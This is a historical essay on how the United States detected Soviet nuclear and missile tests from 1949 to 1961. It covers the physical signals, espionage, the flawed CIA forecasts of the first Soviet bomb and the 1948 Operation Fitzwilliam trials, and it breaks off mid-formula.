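# Long-range detection of Soviet nuclear and missile tests, and its effects on policy

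## The tests, the secrecy and the signals they gave off

Long-range detection means learning of a nuclear or missile test from outside the country conducting it, through signals or material that cross its borders. The United States had its first, improvised network running by the spring of 1949, and that September it collected debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Over the next twelve years the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs, flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, here a missile able to reach the United States from Soviet territory) and put the first satellite into orbit. American officials learned of these advances from fallout, radar, intercepted radio signals, photographs and human sources, and sometimes from the Soviet government.

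### Six dates

- 29 August 1949: the first Soviet fission bomb, which took its energy from splitting plutonium nuclei. It exploded at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Inaugural Soviet Nuclear Test* puts the yield at 22 kilotons, the energy of 22,000 tons of TNT. American intelligence called the test Joe-1.
- 12 August 1953: the first Soviet thermonuclear test, of a bomb that also drew energy from fusing light nuclei. The yield was about 400 kilotons according to Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, an account by a Soviet weapons physicist.
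- 22 November 1955: the first Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. Atomic Archive's *Joe 6/RDS-37* gives 1.6 megatons, or 1,600 kilotons.
- 21 August 1957: the first successful ICBM flight. An R-7 rocket flew from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific.
- 4 October 1957: Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which went up on a rocket of the same type.
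- 1 September 1961: the return to nuclear testing, after an informal moratorium that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had kept since late 1958.

Goncharov calls the 1953 bomb the first prototype of a thermonuclear weapon, partly because its builders made it deliverable by aircraft. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a research note that supports the American physicist Herbert York's analysis, stresses that it was not a "superbomb" because it had a different configuration and a substantially lower yield. Both descriptions are accurate, since the bomb burned fusion fuel but lacked the two-stage design that makes yields of many megatons possible. An outside observer who could establish only that fusion had taken place could not have told whether the bomb had this design, which was the distinction weapon designers cared about most.

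The 1955 figure has a similar limitation. Goncharov reports that the designers replaced some of the fusion fuel with inert material to make the test safer for the population, cutting the yield by about half. Even a perfect measurement from abroad would therefore have understated the bomb's potential yield.

The Presidential Library's *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*, a short Russian account, counts the August 1957 flight as the missile's fourth launch. Engineers had been testing the R-7 since mid-May, and the early flights had exposed serious defects. Failed flights matter for detection because a rocket that breaks up on the way to its target has still left the ground and sent out radio signals.

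The six dates are landmarks in a much longer series. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists 142 Soviet nuclear tests from 1949 through 1961. There was one in 1949, none in 1950 and two in 1951. The annual count then climbed to 34 in 1958, dropped to zero in 1959 and 1960, and reached 59 in 1961.

### Why Moscow wanted secrecy

Stalin's government did not announce the 1949 test (Joe-1). Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified American papers on its detection, writes that Soviet leaders did not want to give the United States an incentive to speed up its own nuclear weapons work. They did not know that Washington had a system for detecting tests, and Burr thinks they were probably stunned when President Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union.

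The Soviet government's fear of revealing a successful test was reasonable. By Burr's account, the Soviet Union could have delivered very few bombs at the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953. If the news had got out before then, it would have alarmed the Soviet Union's rival while the Soviet Union had very little to deter it with.

The Soviet government also kept tests secret from its own soldiers and citizens, sometimes for decades. In September 1954 the army exploded a 40-kiloton bomb near the village of Totskoye, in the Urals, during an exercise with about 45,000 troops. Norris and Cochran, in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a compendium based on the official Russian list of tests, record that the attacking troops learned only the day before that the bomb would be real, and the defending troops did not learn it at all. The government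 claimed for many years that the blast had been a simulation. A Soviet newspaper first confirmed in 1989 that the bomb had been real.

But the policy was not uniform. The government built the ICBM launch site as a top-secret facility but announced the successful flight within a week. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, which probably explains much of the difference between 1949 and 1957. Observers therefore could not take Soviet silence or Soviet claims at face value.

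### What an explosion in the open air gives off

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere sends out light, a pressure wave, some ground shock and a cloud of radioactive debris, even if the government closes the test site and censors its newspapers. *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research*, a survey by the US National Academies of what policing a complete ban on nuclear tests would require, describes all four signals. The signals travel at very different speeds and to very different distances.

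The light from a nuclear explosion arrives first, as a double flash with a very short pulse followed by a longer one. Lightning and ordinary explosives do not produce this pattern, so a recording of it is excellent evidence of a nuclear explosion. But light travels in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides the flash from distant observers on the ground. The 1955 bomb went off 1,550 metres above the ground, and the point of detonation was below the horizon for an observer on flat ground more than about 140 kilometres away. Satellites later solved this problem, but none were watching for flashes in the 1950s.

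The audible sound of a nuclear explosion fades quickly, but Scientific American explains that sound below 20 hertz, too low for the human ear, crosses vast distances in air. The National Academies put most of the explosion's sound energy between 0.02 and 0.5 hertz, or one cycle of pressure every 2 to 50 seconds. This pressure wave travels at about 300 metres a second, so a station 5,000 kilometres away would register it after roughly four and a half hours. Larger explosions produce stronger waves, so the wave's strength gives a rough measure of yield, and its arrival times at several stations give the explosion's position. But the waves are faint, and ocean waves make a steady background at around 0.2 hertz, within the useful band. Volcanic blasts and falling meteors produce short pulses that are easier to mistake for a bomb.

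Ground shock travels even faster and covers the same distance in minutes. But an explosion in the air passes only a little of its energy into the ground, though more if it is close to the surface. Seismographs were therefore poorly suited to detecting bombs dropped from aircraft, and they also recorded many earthquakes.

That leaves the debris, which is the slowest of the signals and by far the richest. When uranium or plutonium nuclei split they leave behind lighter radioactive atoms, the fission products. The fireball turns these to vapour and carries them up, and as the cloud cools they condense into small particles or onto dust from the ground. The heavier particles fall near the site. The lighter ones drift with the wind for thousands of kilometres, and anyone with an aircraft and a paper filter can collect them outside the country's borders. The wait is days to weeks, and it depends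 on the weather. Rain can wash the particles out of the air before they reach a collector, although it has little effect on those fission products that are inert gases. One of these is xenon, which, according to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring*, instruments can detect thousands of kilometres from an explosion. (The CTBTO is the international body that prepares to enforce the test ban.)

The debris can also help date a test, because each radioactive isotope in it has its own fixed half-life. *Half-life (radiological)*, from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, defines this as the time in which half the atoms of a radioactive isotope decay into another isotope. Half-lives range from millionths of a second to billions of years.

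Because the fission products decay at different rates, their mixture changes with age in a known way. Take molybdenum-99, with a half-life of 2.75 days, and barium-140, with one of 12.75 days. If R(0) is the ratio of molybdenum to barium atoms at the moment of the explosion, and T₁ and T₂ are the two half-lives, then the ratio after t days is

R(t) = R(0) × 2^(−t × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

Eleven days after the explosion, four half-lives of molybdenum have passed and a sixteenth of it is left, while more than half of the barium remains. The ratio of molybdenum to barium has therefore dropped to about a ninth of its starting value. A chemist who knows the starting ratio, R(0), from earlier bombs can measure the current ratio, R(t), in a sample and solve for t, the time since the explosion. An error of 10 per cent in the ratio shifts the calculated date by only about half a day. The sample must be fresh,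 however, because less than a millionth of the molybdenum is left after two months.

The same arithmetic distinguishes a bomb from a leaking reactor. A reactor makes fission products over months, so different pairs of isotopes give different ages, while a bomb makes them all at once, so the ages agree. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes how American chemists calculated a "radioactive birthday" for each of several isotopes in a sample and concluded that an explosion was the cause only if the birthdays agreed.

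Detection is still not certain, because a small explosion on a cloudy day with heavy rain might leave very little for anyone abroad to find. Burying a test hides it more thoroughly. The National Academies report that, in American experience, a depth of 107 metres contains the gases from a one-kiloton explosion, and the depth needed rises with the cube root of the yield. A bomb the size of Joe-1 would have needed about 300 metres. The totals in Norris and Cochran imply that the Soviet Union conducted only two of its 221 tests through 1962 underground.

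### What a missile launch gives off

Outsiders can track a test missile by radar and pick up the radio signals around it. Most of the activity they can detect is over in half an hour, and the test leaves no radioactive cloud to sample afterwards.

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for only a few minutes. It then coasts on a high arc, mostly outside the atmosphere, and falls back at its target. Radar works by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes, and an ordinary radar of the 1950s needed a clear line to the target, so the curve of the Earth hid a rocket on its launch pad from any set beyond the border. Height changes that. If R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, a radar on the ground has a clear line to an object at height h out to a distance of

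d = √(2Rh + h²)

A radar on the ground has a line of sight to a missile at a height of 100 kilometres from up to about 1,100 kilometres away. For a missile at 1,000 kilometres, roughly the top of the arc for a flight from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, the distance is about 3,700 kilometres. A well-placed radar in a neighbouring country could therefore follow part of a flight without a view of the launch site.

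Once the engines stop, gravity alone determines the missile's path until it reenters the atmosphere. A radar that measures position and speed during even a short part of this unpowered flight lets its operators calculate roughly where the missile will land and, with less precision, where it came from. The radar's power limits its range. The pulse spreads out on its way to the missile and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so doubling the distance cuts the returning signal to a sixteenth.

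Engineers can't inspect a test missile after its flight, so they fit it with instruments and a transmitter that sends back measurements, called telemetry, of pressure, temperature, acceleration and other conditions during the flight. An eavesdropper with a clear line of sight to the missile can record the telemetry as well as its owners can, but the curves are unlabeled, so the eavesdropper has to work out which one shows fuel pressure and which shows the temperature of the nose.

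The test range on the ground generates its own radio traffic, because a launch crew, a chain of tracking stations and a party waiting in the impact area thousands of kilometres away have to coordinate. Shortwave radio reflects off the upper atmosphere, so it carries well past the horizon. Communications intelligence is information drawn from such messages and from the pattern of who transmits to whom and how often, which can be informative even when the messages are in unreadable code. Unlike radar echoes and fission products, this traffic can begin before the launch.

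Signals from a missile flight can't be collected afterwards, so a radar or receiver that is off or pointing the wrong way during the flight misses them for good. Bomb debris stays in the air for days, and a second aircraft can go back for more. Sputnik was an exception among the missile launches because it kept orbiting, and its designers gave it a transmitter that amateurs across the world could hear.

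### The American agencies and the four questions

Three American organisations collected and assessed most of the evidence. AFOAT-1, a secret Air Force office, ran nuclear test detection from the late 1940s, after General Eisenhower ordered the work in September 1947. Its successor, the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), dates from 1959, according to the 16th Air Force's *Unit Fact Sheets*. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947, ran spies, later flew photographic aircraft, and was responsible for estimates of what the Soviet Union had and would soon have. The National Security Agency, which Truman set up in 1952, intercepted foreign communications and broke codes.

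The Americans monitoring Soviet tests were about as secretive as the people they watched. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, notes that the Air Force did not admit until 1975 that the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) operated the detection system. In 1949 the secrecy had a practical use, because the Soviet government would have trouble evading detection if it did not know how its tests were detected.

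"Detection" is a loose word for what these agencies needed, and four questions break it up.

- Did something happen? The evidence has to stand out from earthquakes, volcanoes, ordinary radio chatter and rumour.
- When and where? Fission products can date an explosion closely but place it only as well as anyone can reconstruct the winds, whereas pressure waves can do both if enough stations record them.
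- What was it? A yield or a flight path is only part of the answer. The 1953 and 1955 bombs both burned fusion fuel, and the difference between them was in the design.
- Was more coming? Fallout, pressure waves and radar echoes exist only after the event, so any warning had to come from somewhere else: a human source, an intercepted message, a photograph of a site under construction, or a Soviet statement that someone in Washington was prepared to believe.

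## What spies, defectors and forecasts told each side

In the 1940s, governments had to rely mostly on informants and stolen documents to learn whether a rival would soon have a bomb. The Soviet Union had agents inside the American bomb project, while the United States had intercepted letters, freight documents from an East German chemical works and a few defectors. American analysts used these sources to estimate when the first Soviet bomb would be ready, but their best guess was almost four years too late.

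### What Soviet agents took from the Manhattan Project

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme, passed its secrets to Soviet intelligence, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The historian David Holloway reports in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994) that Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, and Yuli Khariton, who ran its weapon design, based the first Soviet bomb on that description.

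Kurchatov was receiving intelligence during the war, while the Americans were still building their bomb. The evidence includes about 300 pages of papers that the KGB later gave to Russian historians of science, among them Kurchatov's comments on the value of the spies' material. Holloway points out that the scientific intuition praised in an older Soviet biography of Kurchatov rested on detailed knowledge of the American work. In 1992 the Russian atomic ministry insisted on withdrawing the journal issue that printed the papers, because two of them, including a description of the bomb, might breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1945 design was probably fairly complete, since officials still worried about printing it 47 years later.

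Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, also passed information to Moscow. The website Weapons and Warfare credits Fuchs and Hall together with saving the Soviet Union "probably a year to two years". Burr gives the same figure for all Soviet spying on the American programme. Neither explains how such a figure could be calculated. Steury (2005) points out in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that some of the Soviet advantage did not come from spies. After Hiroshima, Soviet physicists knew for certain that a bomb would work, and the American government had published an official account of how it developed one.

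### Letters, freight papers and calcium

American and British intelligence had nobody comparable inside the Soviet project. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game* (2004), the Soviet government built its nuclear cities in dense forest deep in the interior and left them off the maps. But it had also recruited well over a hundred German technicians, grouped around a few good scientists, who wrote letters home. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the CIA, wrote in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967) that intercepting these letters was far more useful than trying to place agents in East German institutes.

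Soviet censors heavily cut the letters from German scientists in the Soviet Union, and from 1947 every letter carried the same Moscow post-box address, so analysts had to rely on the minor details that remained. In 1951 British analysts located a group of German biophysicists by comparing the weather described in the letters on particular days with Soviet weather charts for those days. After about a dozen comparisons, only one stretch of the Urals matched them all. Another letter described a journey that began with a day in a city with an underground railway, which had to be Moscow, and ended with five hours on a train and two on a bus. Railway timetables pointed to Kyshtym, near the reactor that had made the plutonium for Joe-1, but the analysts worked this out two years after the test.

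The best lead before the test came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant volunteered in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (Lowenhaupt, 1973) describes how the American and British offices followed up his report. By mid-January they knew that the Soviet customer wanted 30 tons a month, distilled for purity. American firms were making three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes, and no German industry had ever needed calcium that pure in such amounts.

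A bomb programme needed calcium, however, to strip the oxygen or fluorine from uranium compounds. This leaves uranium metal, the fuel for a reactor that turns some of its uranium into plutonium. The calcium has to be very pure because traces of boron left in the metal absorb the neutrons that keep the reactor going. Freeing one uranium atom takes two calcium atoms, which together weigh about a third as much, so 30 tons of calcium could yield at most about 89 tons of uranium. The analysts' figure of up to 60 tons a month allows for waste.

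An American source with access to records at the Bitterfeld plant then brought out shipping papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for a post box at Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. The analysts knew from a letter and a returned scientist that German uranium specialists under Nikolaus Riehl were working there. A laboratory in Iowa tested samples of the calcium and found them good enough for American atomic use. By the end of 1947, Washington knew where the Soviet Union was making uranium metal in quantity and had good reason to think the metal was meant for producing plutonium.

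In 1948, British and American officers planned to sabotage the calcium shipments by adding specially enriched boron. The British agent at Bitterfeld refused to add as much as the plan required, for fear of getting caught, and the Soviet test ended the scheme. Soviet defectors contributed little before the test. One, nicknamed Gong, came over in 1949 with knowledge of Soviet research on separating uranium isotopes. A better-placed defector, a colonel nicknamed Icarus, had handled supplies for the atomic programme but did not come over until 1950.

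### Forecasting the first Soviet bomb

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to turn such material into a national judgement. Its first attempt, in October 1946, was one paragraph in a paper on Soviet weapons, and the drafters warned that such projections were "at best educated guesswork". The projections became more precise over the next three years but, Steury observes, less accurate.

| Date of the forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
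|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, sent Truman the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which called a first Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". It also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which would have encouraged a late estimate. The State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission all agreed with the paper and so shared the CIA's mistake.

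A joint committee of the agencies made the July 1949 forecast. A State Department official commenting on it wrote that the committee now had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. Most plutonium reactors of the time needed either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow their neutrons. If the Soviet Union relied on heavy water alone, it could not have a bomb before mid-1951. There were "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite, but the committee could not rule it out and had signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium, so it kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the reactor that made the plutonium for Joe-1 did use graphite, so the American agencies had good information about a part of the Soviet programme that did not produce the first bomb.

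Analysts could have corrected this using the purity figures from Bitterfeld. Heavy-water reactors tolerate more impurities than graphite ones, and the Soviet calcium was pure enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt later thought it odd that nobody had taken this as a sign of graphite reactors. His explanation was that the United States used its purest uranium in both kinds of reactor, and the analysts assumed the Russians might do the same.

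Steury dates the last appearance of the mid-1953 forecast to 24 August 1949, five days before the test, but Burr cites a later one. On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion and three days before Truman announced it, Hillenkoetter's Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date. American aircraft had by then been collecting debris from the test for over two weeks. According to Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Hillenkoetter had given Truman a report on 9 September of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis.

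### Why the forecasts were wrong

The two dates in the forecasts were wrong for different reasons. The analysts based the earliest date on American experience. The first American reactor started up in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded 31 months later, in July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had at best a very small pilot reactor. They assumed, as the worst case, that it would advance from there at the American pace. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave them January 1950 as the earliest date.

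The estimated pace was about right, but the starting date was wrong. The first Soviet reactor had started up on 25 December 1946, and 31 months later was late July 1949, about five weeks before the actual test. The close match is partly luck. The analysts did have a clue to the reactor. In February 1947 the Soviet customer sent Bitterfeld much more realistic purity requirements, which Lowenhaupt later realised came from experience with a working reactor. At the time his office attributed them to a smaller experiment, and its guesses were about six months late.

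The mid-1953 date depended much more on estimates of Soviet uranium. Western geologists knew of no rich ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts based their figures on prewar surveys. In 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. The calcium implied a much larger programme. Burr and Steury both fault the office for neglecting the Bitterfeld reports, but Lowenhaupt recalls that his colleagues added their findings to the 1948 and 1949 estimates as fast as they produced them. The June 1947 summary partly supports his account. In it, the analysts inferred two large plutonium reactors from the calcium but noted that the known ore could not support them. They had read the clandestine evidence but trusted the geology more, which Lowenhaupt calls "hubris". By 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the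 Urals, of which Western intelligence had no direct evidence.

The ore figures were also a poor reason to predict a late first bomb. The 514 tons of oxide would contain roughly 435 tons of uranium, and Lowenhaupt puts the first loading of two large reactors at about 200 tons. That supply would have limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could make, but it seems unlikely to have delayed the first one until 1953. Steury thinks the analysts also had too much faith in Western export controls on equipment.

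The forecasters also left out espionage. They did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project, and still did not in July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest. This omission explains only some of the error. If spying saved one or two years, a Soviet bomb without it would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years or more before mid-1953.

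The last problem was the office itself, which wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 but devoted none to the Soviet bomb. Its staff were busy with the Berlin blockade, the Italian election and whether Stalin wanted war. Burr describes analysts so detached from scientific intelligence that they kept repeating the joint committee's date. Steury, however, notes that the people who followed the Soviet bomb were nuclear physicists and engineers, who may have been uneasy with the "softer" reports of secret agents. Both accounts could be true, but of different people. Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained to Hillenkoetter on 29 September of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant the reliance on prewar geology.

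Historians still disagree about how atomic intelligence could have been improved. *Book Review Roundtable: The Nuclear Spies* discusses a book by Houghton, who favours central control of such intelligence. One reviewer, Rovner, argues that the real obstacle was the growing exclusion of scientists outside government. The Bitterfeld case gives some support to each side. One central office had both the calcium and ore figures, and outside chemists had helped it interpret the calcium figures, but it chose the wrong number.

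Hillenkoetter defended the record before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October 1949, saying "I don't think we were taken by surprise" and calling the mistake an "error of a few months". The error was that small only if measured from mid-1950, the date he had described to Truman as remotely possible. A CIA paper issued after the explosion, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)*, also compared the test date with mid-1950.

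The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, read out the estimates that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called this a "very bad mis-estimate" and said he had heard nothing to assure him that the country would have an adequate intelligence organisation in future. Representative Chet Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have stumbled on the best way to build a bomb without help. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was very good. Much of the answer emerged a few months later, when Fuchs was arrested.

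### The Germans who came back

Missile intelligence depended even more on Germans. From 1947 the Soviet Union had moved German missile specialists to its own territory, along with V-2 rockets, the ballistic missiles that Germany had fired at London and Antwerp. Until the early 1950s, people who had fled to West Germany were the only American source on Soviet missiles, according to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020). In 1951 the American services and the CIA set up a group in Frankfurt to interrogate German scientists who came over to the West. The Soviet Union sent almost all the specialists back to East Germany by 1953 and the rest by 1955.

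These men had been at the Kapustin Yar test range for the V-2 launches of 1947, and they could name Soviet engineers and describe several sites. They knew the improved V-2 designs in detail because they had worked on them. But no missile they worked on ever entered service, and the Soviet Union ran a separate programme that they had no access to. They stopped working directly on long-range designs in 1951. An interrogator could therefore get an honest and accurate account from a returnee and still learn almost nothing about the missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

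The early reports carried caveats about their limited sources, and David finds that many of their conclusions were wrong. One joint American and British paper raised the possibility that the Soviet Union would be producing about 700 improved V-2s a month by the end of 1952. But the interrogations helped later, because some names from them apparently reappeared in intercepted messages about the new launch site at Tyuratam.

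The atomic scientists came home later still. The Soviets first kept them away from secret work for a "cooling-off" period of about three years, and the last large group reached East Germany in April 1955. Several leading men refused to talk to Western intelligence, but many of their subordinates agreed. Riehl defected when he learned that he could not keep the proceeds of his Stalin Prize. Lowenhaupt calls the technical detail from these sources astonishingly rich and doubts that analysts could have understood later aerial photographs of the Soviet uranium plants without it. But the information was old, since most of it described work from before 1952.

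The Germans' mathematics for gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes by forcing a gas through fine pores, used almost the same symbols and formulae that the Americans knew. Somebody looked up Fuchs's wartime papers on the subject and found that the Germans had taken theirs from those papers.

Human witnesses were also poor at remembering dates. The National Security Archive describes an informant who saw a light on the horizon like a bright sun shining through haze. This was very probably the two-stage hydrogen bomb test of 22 November 1955, but he remembered the date as 8 December, 16 days late. A chemist with a fresh sample of fission products should be able to date a test more accurately than that.

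### Who learned more, and when

On the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union clearly got more from its human sources than the West did. Fuchs gave it a design that the Americans had shown to work, early enough for Soviet engineers to build from. The best Western source at Bitterfeld was at a factory that supplied calcium to the Soviet program. He could list every box that left the factory, but he couldn't see the reactors or the bomb. His reports gave Washington real warning of what sort of weapon the Soviet Union was after and roughly how large the effort was, but analysts had to rely on assumptions to estimate when the bomb would be ready.

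American technical collection proved that Joe-1 had exploded, but gave no warning of it. Several laboratories could check the proof independently, which they could not do with a spy's report, and Truman could not have announced a Soviet atomic explosion on the basis of some freight papers. Human sources did contribute to the proof indirectly. Lowenhaupt, who had an interest in saying so, claims that early findings about the German scientists helped persuade the Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test well before anyone expected one.

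The Soviet Union also learned the Americans' secret detection method from its spies at the British Embassy, according to Burr. Britain was an obvious weak point because Washington had asked for its help in collecting and analysing the debris. Burr does not name the spies. Lowenhaupt mentions two Soviet agents with access to Anglo-American secrets: Donald Maclean, who had been secretary to the two countries' joint atomic policy committee, and Kim Philby, the British intelligence service's representative to the CIA. However, he discusses them as a danger to the Bitterfeld agent and does not connect either of them with this leak.

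Knowing the method did not lead the Soviet government to move its tests underground.

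## Trials of detection methods before 1949

At the start of 1947 nobody in the American government was watching for foreign atomic tests, and few officials thought it urgent. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, both believed the Soviet Union was a decade away from a bomb. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three Navy scientists who worked on detection, recall this in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*.

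### How the Air Force got the job

Lewis Strauss was one of the first members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the bomb programme. In April 1947 he asked what the military was doing to detect Soviet tests, and suggested that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to learn of one. Strauss pushed the idea harder than anyone, but the CIA's predecessor had already proposed it to Groves in September 1946, according to Northrup and Rock, two officials who later wrote AFOAT-1's history for a CIA journal. The CIA's predecessor also called for a committee of the interested agencies on 14 March 1947, and Northrup and Rock leave open whether Strauss had prompted that.

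In June Hillenkoetter estimated that a working system would take two years. The Commission's chairman called this unacceptable. Strauss went to James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, who had assumed that somebody was already monitoring for Soviet tests. According to Invention & Technology, Strauss warned him that if the armed services refused to do the monitoring, the Commission would have to ask Congress for aircraft, and Congress would then discover that nobody had been doing it.

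On 16 September 1947 Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later they became the independent US Air Force. He told them to use existing people and equipment as far as possible, but his order gave them no money or priority. The first network was running routinely in the spring of 1949, so Hillenkoetter's estimate of two years was about right.

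Experts disagreed about whether long-range detection was possible. The agencies' committee had concluded that sufficiently sensitive instruments existed or could be developed. In December 1947 a panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" about this. Oppenheimer thought that the debris particles from a bomb exploded high in the air would be too few and too small to collect. At a meeting in March 1948, Air Force and Commission scientists agreed that only seismographs had promise, and only for explosions on the ground.

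Frederick Henriques attended that meeting as chief scientist of Tracerlab, a young Boston company that made radiation instruments. After calculating for most of the night, he concluded that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles large enough for a filter to catch, even if it exploded high above the ground. The Air Force had a chance to check this about six weeks later.

### Operation Fitzwilliam

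The United States had scheduled three tests of new bomb designs, called Sandstone, at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific for April and May 1948. The Air Force added a detection experiment, Operation Fitzwilliam, to the series. According to the Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948), the yields were about 38, 48 and 19 kilotons. The third test therefore had a yield close to Joe-1's. Each bomb stood on a steel tower about 60 metres high.

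Preparations for Operation Fitzwilliam were hasty. The office that became AFOAT-1 began to take shape only in December 1947, after the other agencies had designed much of their equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) describes the work as mainly a test of what each agency already had. Many operators had taken only a two-week course.

| Method | Greatest distance at which it worked | Main weakness |
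|---|---|---|
| Microphones | 1,600 to 2,700 km, depending on the test | Nobody understood well how sound travels in the upper atmosphere |
| Seismographs | 800 km | They could not tell an explosion from a small earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | about 1,000 km | Little debris reaches the ground farther away |
| Filters on aircraft | eastward to Tripoli, over halfway round the world | The aircraft had to fly through the debris |

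The microphones picked up pressure waves that had periods of more than 10 seconds and lasted several minutes. Wind was the main source of noise, and the Naval Ordnance Laboratory reduced it by connecting one microphone to 12 air intakes. The pressure wave is long enough to reach all the intakes almost together, so its effects add up, while small gusts differ from intake to intake and partly cancel. With n intakes, the signal-to-noise ratio should improve by a factor of √n, or about 3.5 for 12 intakes.

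The Navy had planned groups of microphones at roughly 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 kilometres, but the second and third distances were out of range. The Army had six stations spread from Kyoto to Frankfurt. Its trial was the most realistic, because the operators had no notice of the explosions and had to pick out anything unusual for themselves. But Kyoto is about 3,700 kilometres from Eniwetok and Frankfurt is much farther, so neither station could have been expected to detect anything.

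In its secret Project Mogul, the U.S. Air Force also tried to detect explosions with microphones carried by balloons. Sound travels more slowly in cold air and bends towards the layer where it is slowest, so a cold layer high in the atmosphere can trap sound and carry it a long way. The microphones had to stay in that layer, so the project needed balloons that would float at a constant height instead of rising until they burst. New York University worked on the project under contract. For Fitzwilliam, the Air Force planned two balloon stations, about 640 and 1,600 kilometres from the explosions, to compare pressure changes on the ground with those 15 kilometres up. The summary of results gives no separate range for the balloons, and the Air Force concluded that detection by sound needed much more research before anyone could judge its reliability.

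The seismographs did worse. Even the signals they recorded within 800 kilometres had travelled at the speed of sound in water, and such signals would be little help in detecting a bomb exploded in landlocked Central Asia. The Air Force thought seismographs should be quite useful for detecting underground or underwater explosions if someone could learn to distinguish these from earthquakes.

The results for radiation counters on the ground are harder to interpret. The Air Force put their range at about 1,000 kilometres and attributed this limit to the thinness of the debris at ground level, not to the instruments. But Friedman and colleagues report that a gamma-ray counter on a roof in Washington, more than 11,000 kilometres from Eniwetok, responded after the tests, at roughly the same time as filters on a nearby dock and counters on balloons. They concede that many of their roughly 75 counters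 gave only marginal detections. A good counter in a favourable location could apparently detect the debris from much farther away than the Air Force's figure suggests, but not reliably.

### Why the filters won

Each aircraft filter was a sheet of paper, 20 by 46 centimetres, of a type designed for protection against chemical weapons. A scoop under a B-29 bomber forced air through it. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV* gives the flow as about 850 cubic metres an hour. Concentrating the debris from so much air made it possible to detect radioactivity about a thousand times more dilute than a counter could measure directly. The filters also gave chemists the sample they needed to prove that the radioactivity came from a bomb.

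About 50 aircraft took some 3,000 readings. They collected debris from all three explosions and followed the first cloud east to Tripoli. When scientists laid the filters on photographic film, the film showed separate spots, not the even darkening they had expected from single atoms of fission products attached to dust. Tracerlab isolated 300 of the particles responsible, most of them spheres, between 2 and 45 thousandths of a millimetre across. Henriques had been right that the debris condenses, at least for a bomb on a tower. Tanks of air from the same clouds contained no significant amount of radioactive xenon gas.

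Natural radioactivity complicated the readings. The ground gives off radon, whose decay products stick to dust and collect on filters. Fortunately, most of this activity halves every 30 to 50 minutes, so after four hours only about a sixty-fourth of it is left. The total activity A of fission products falls much more slowly once they are a few days old. In theory it follows

A = k × t^(−1.2)

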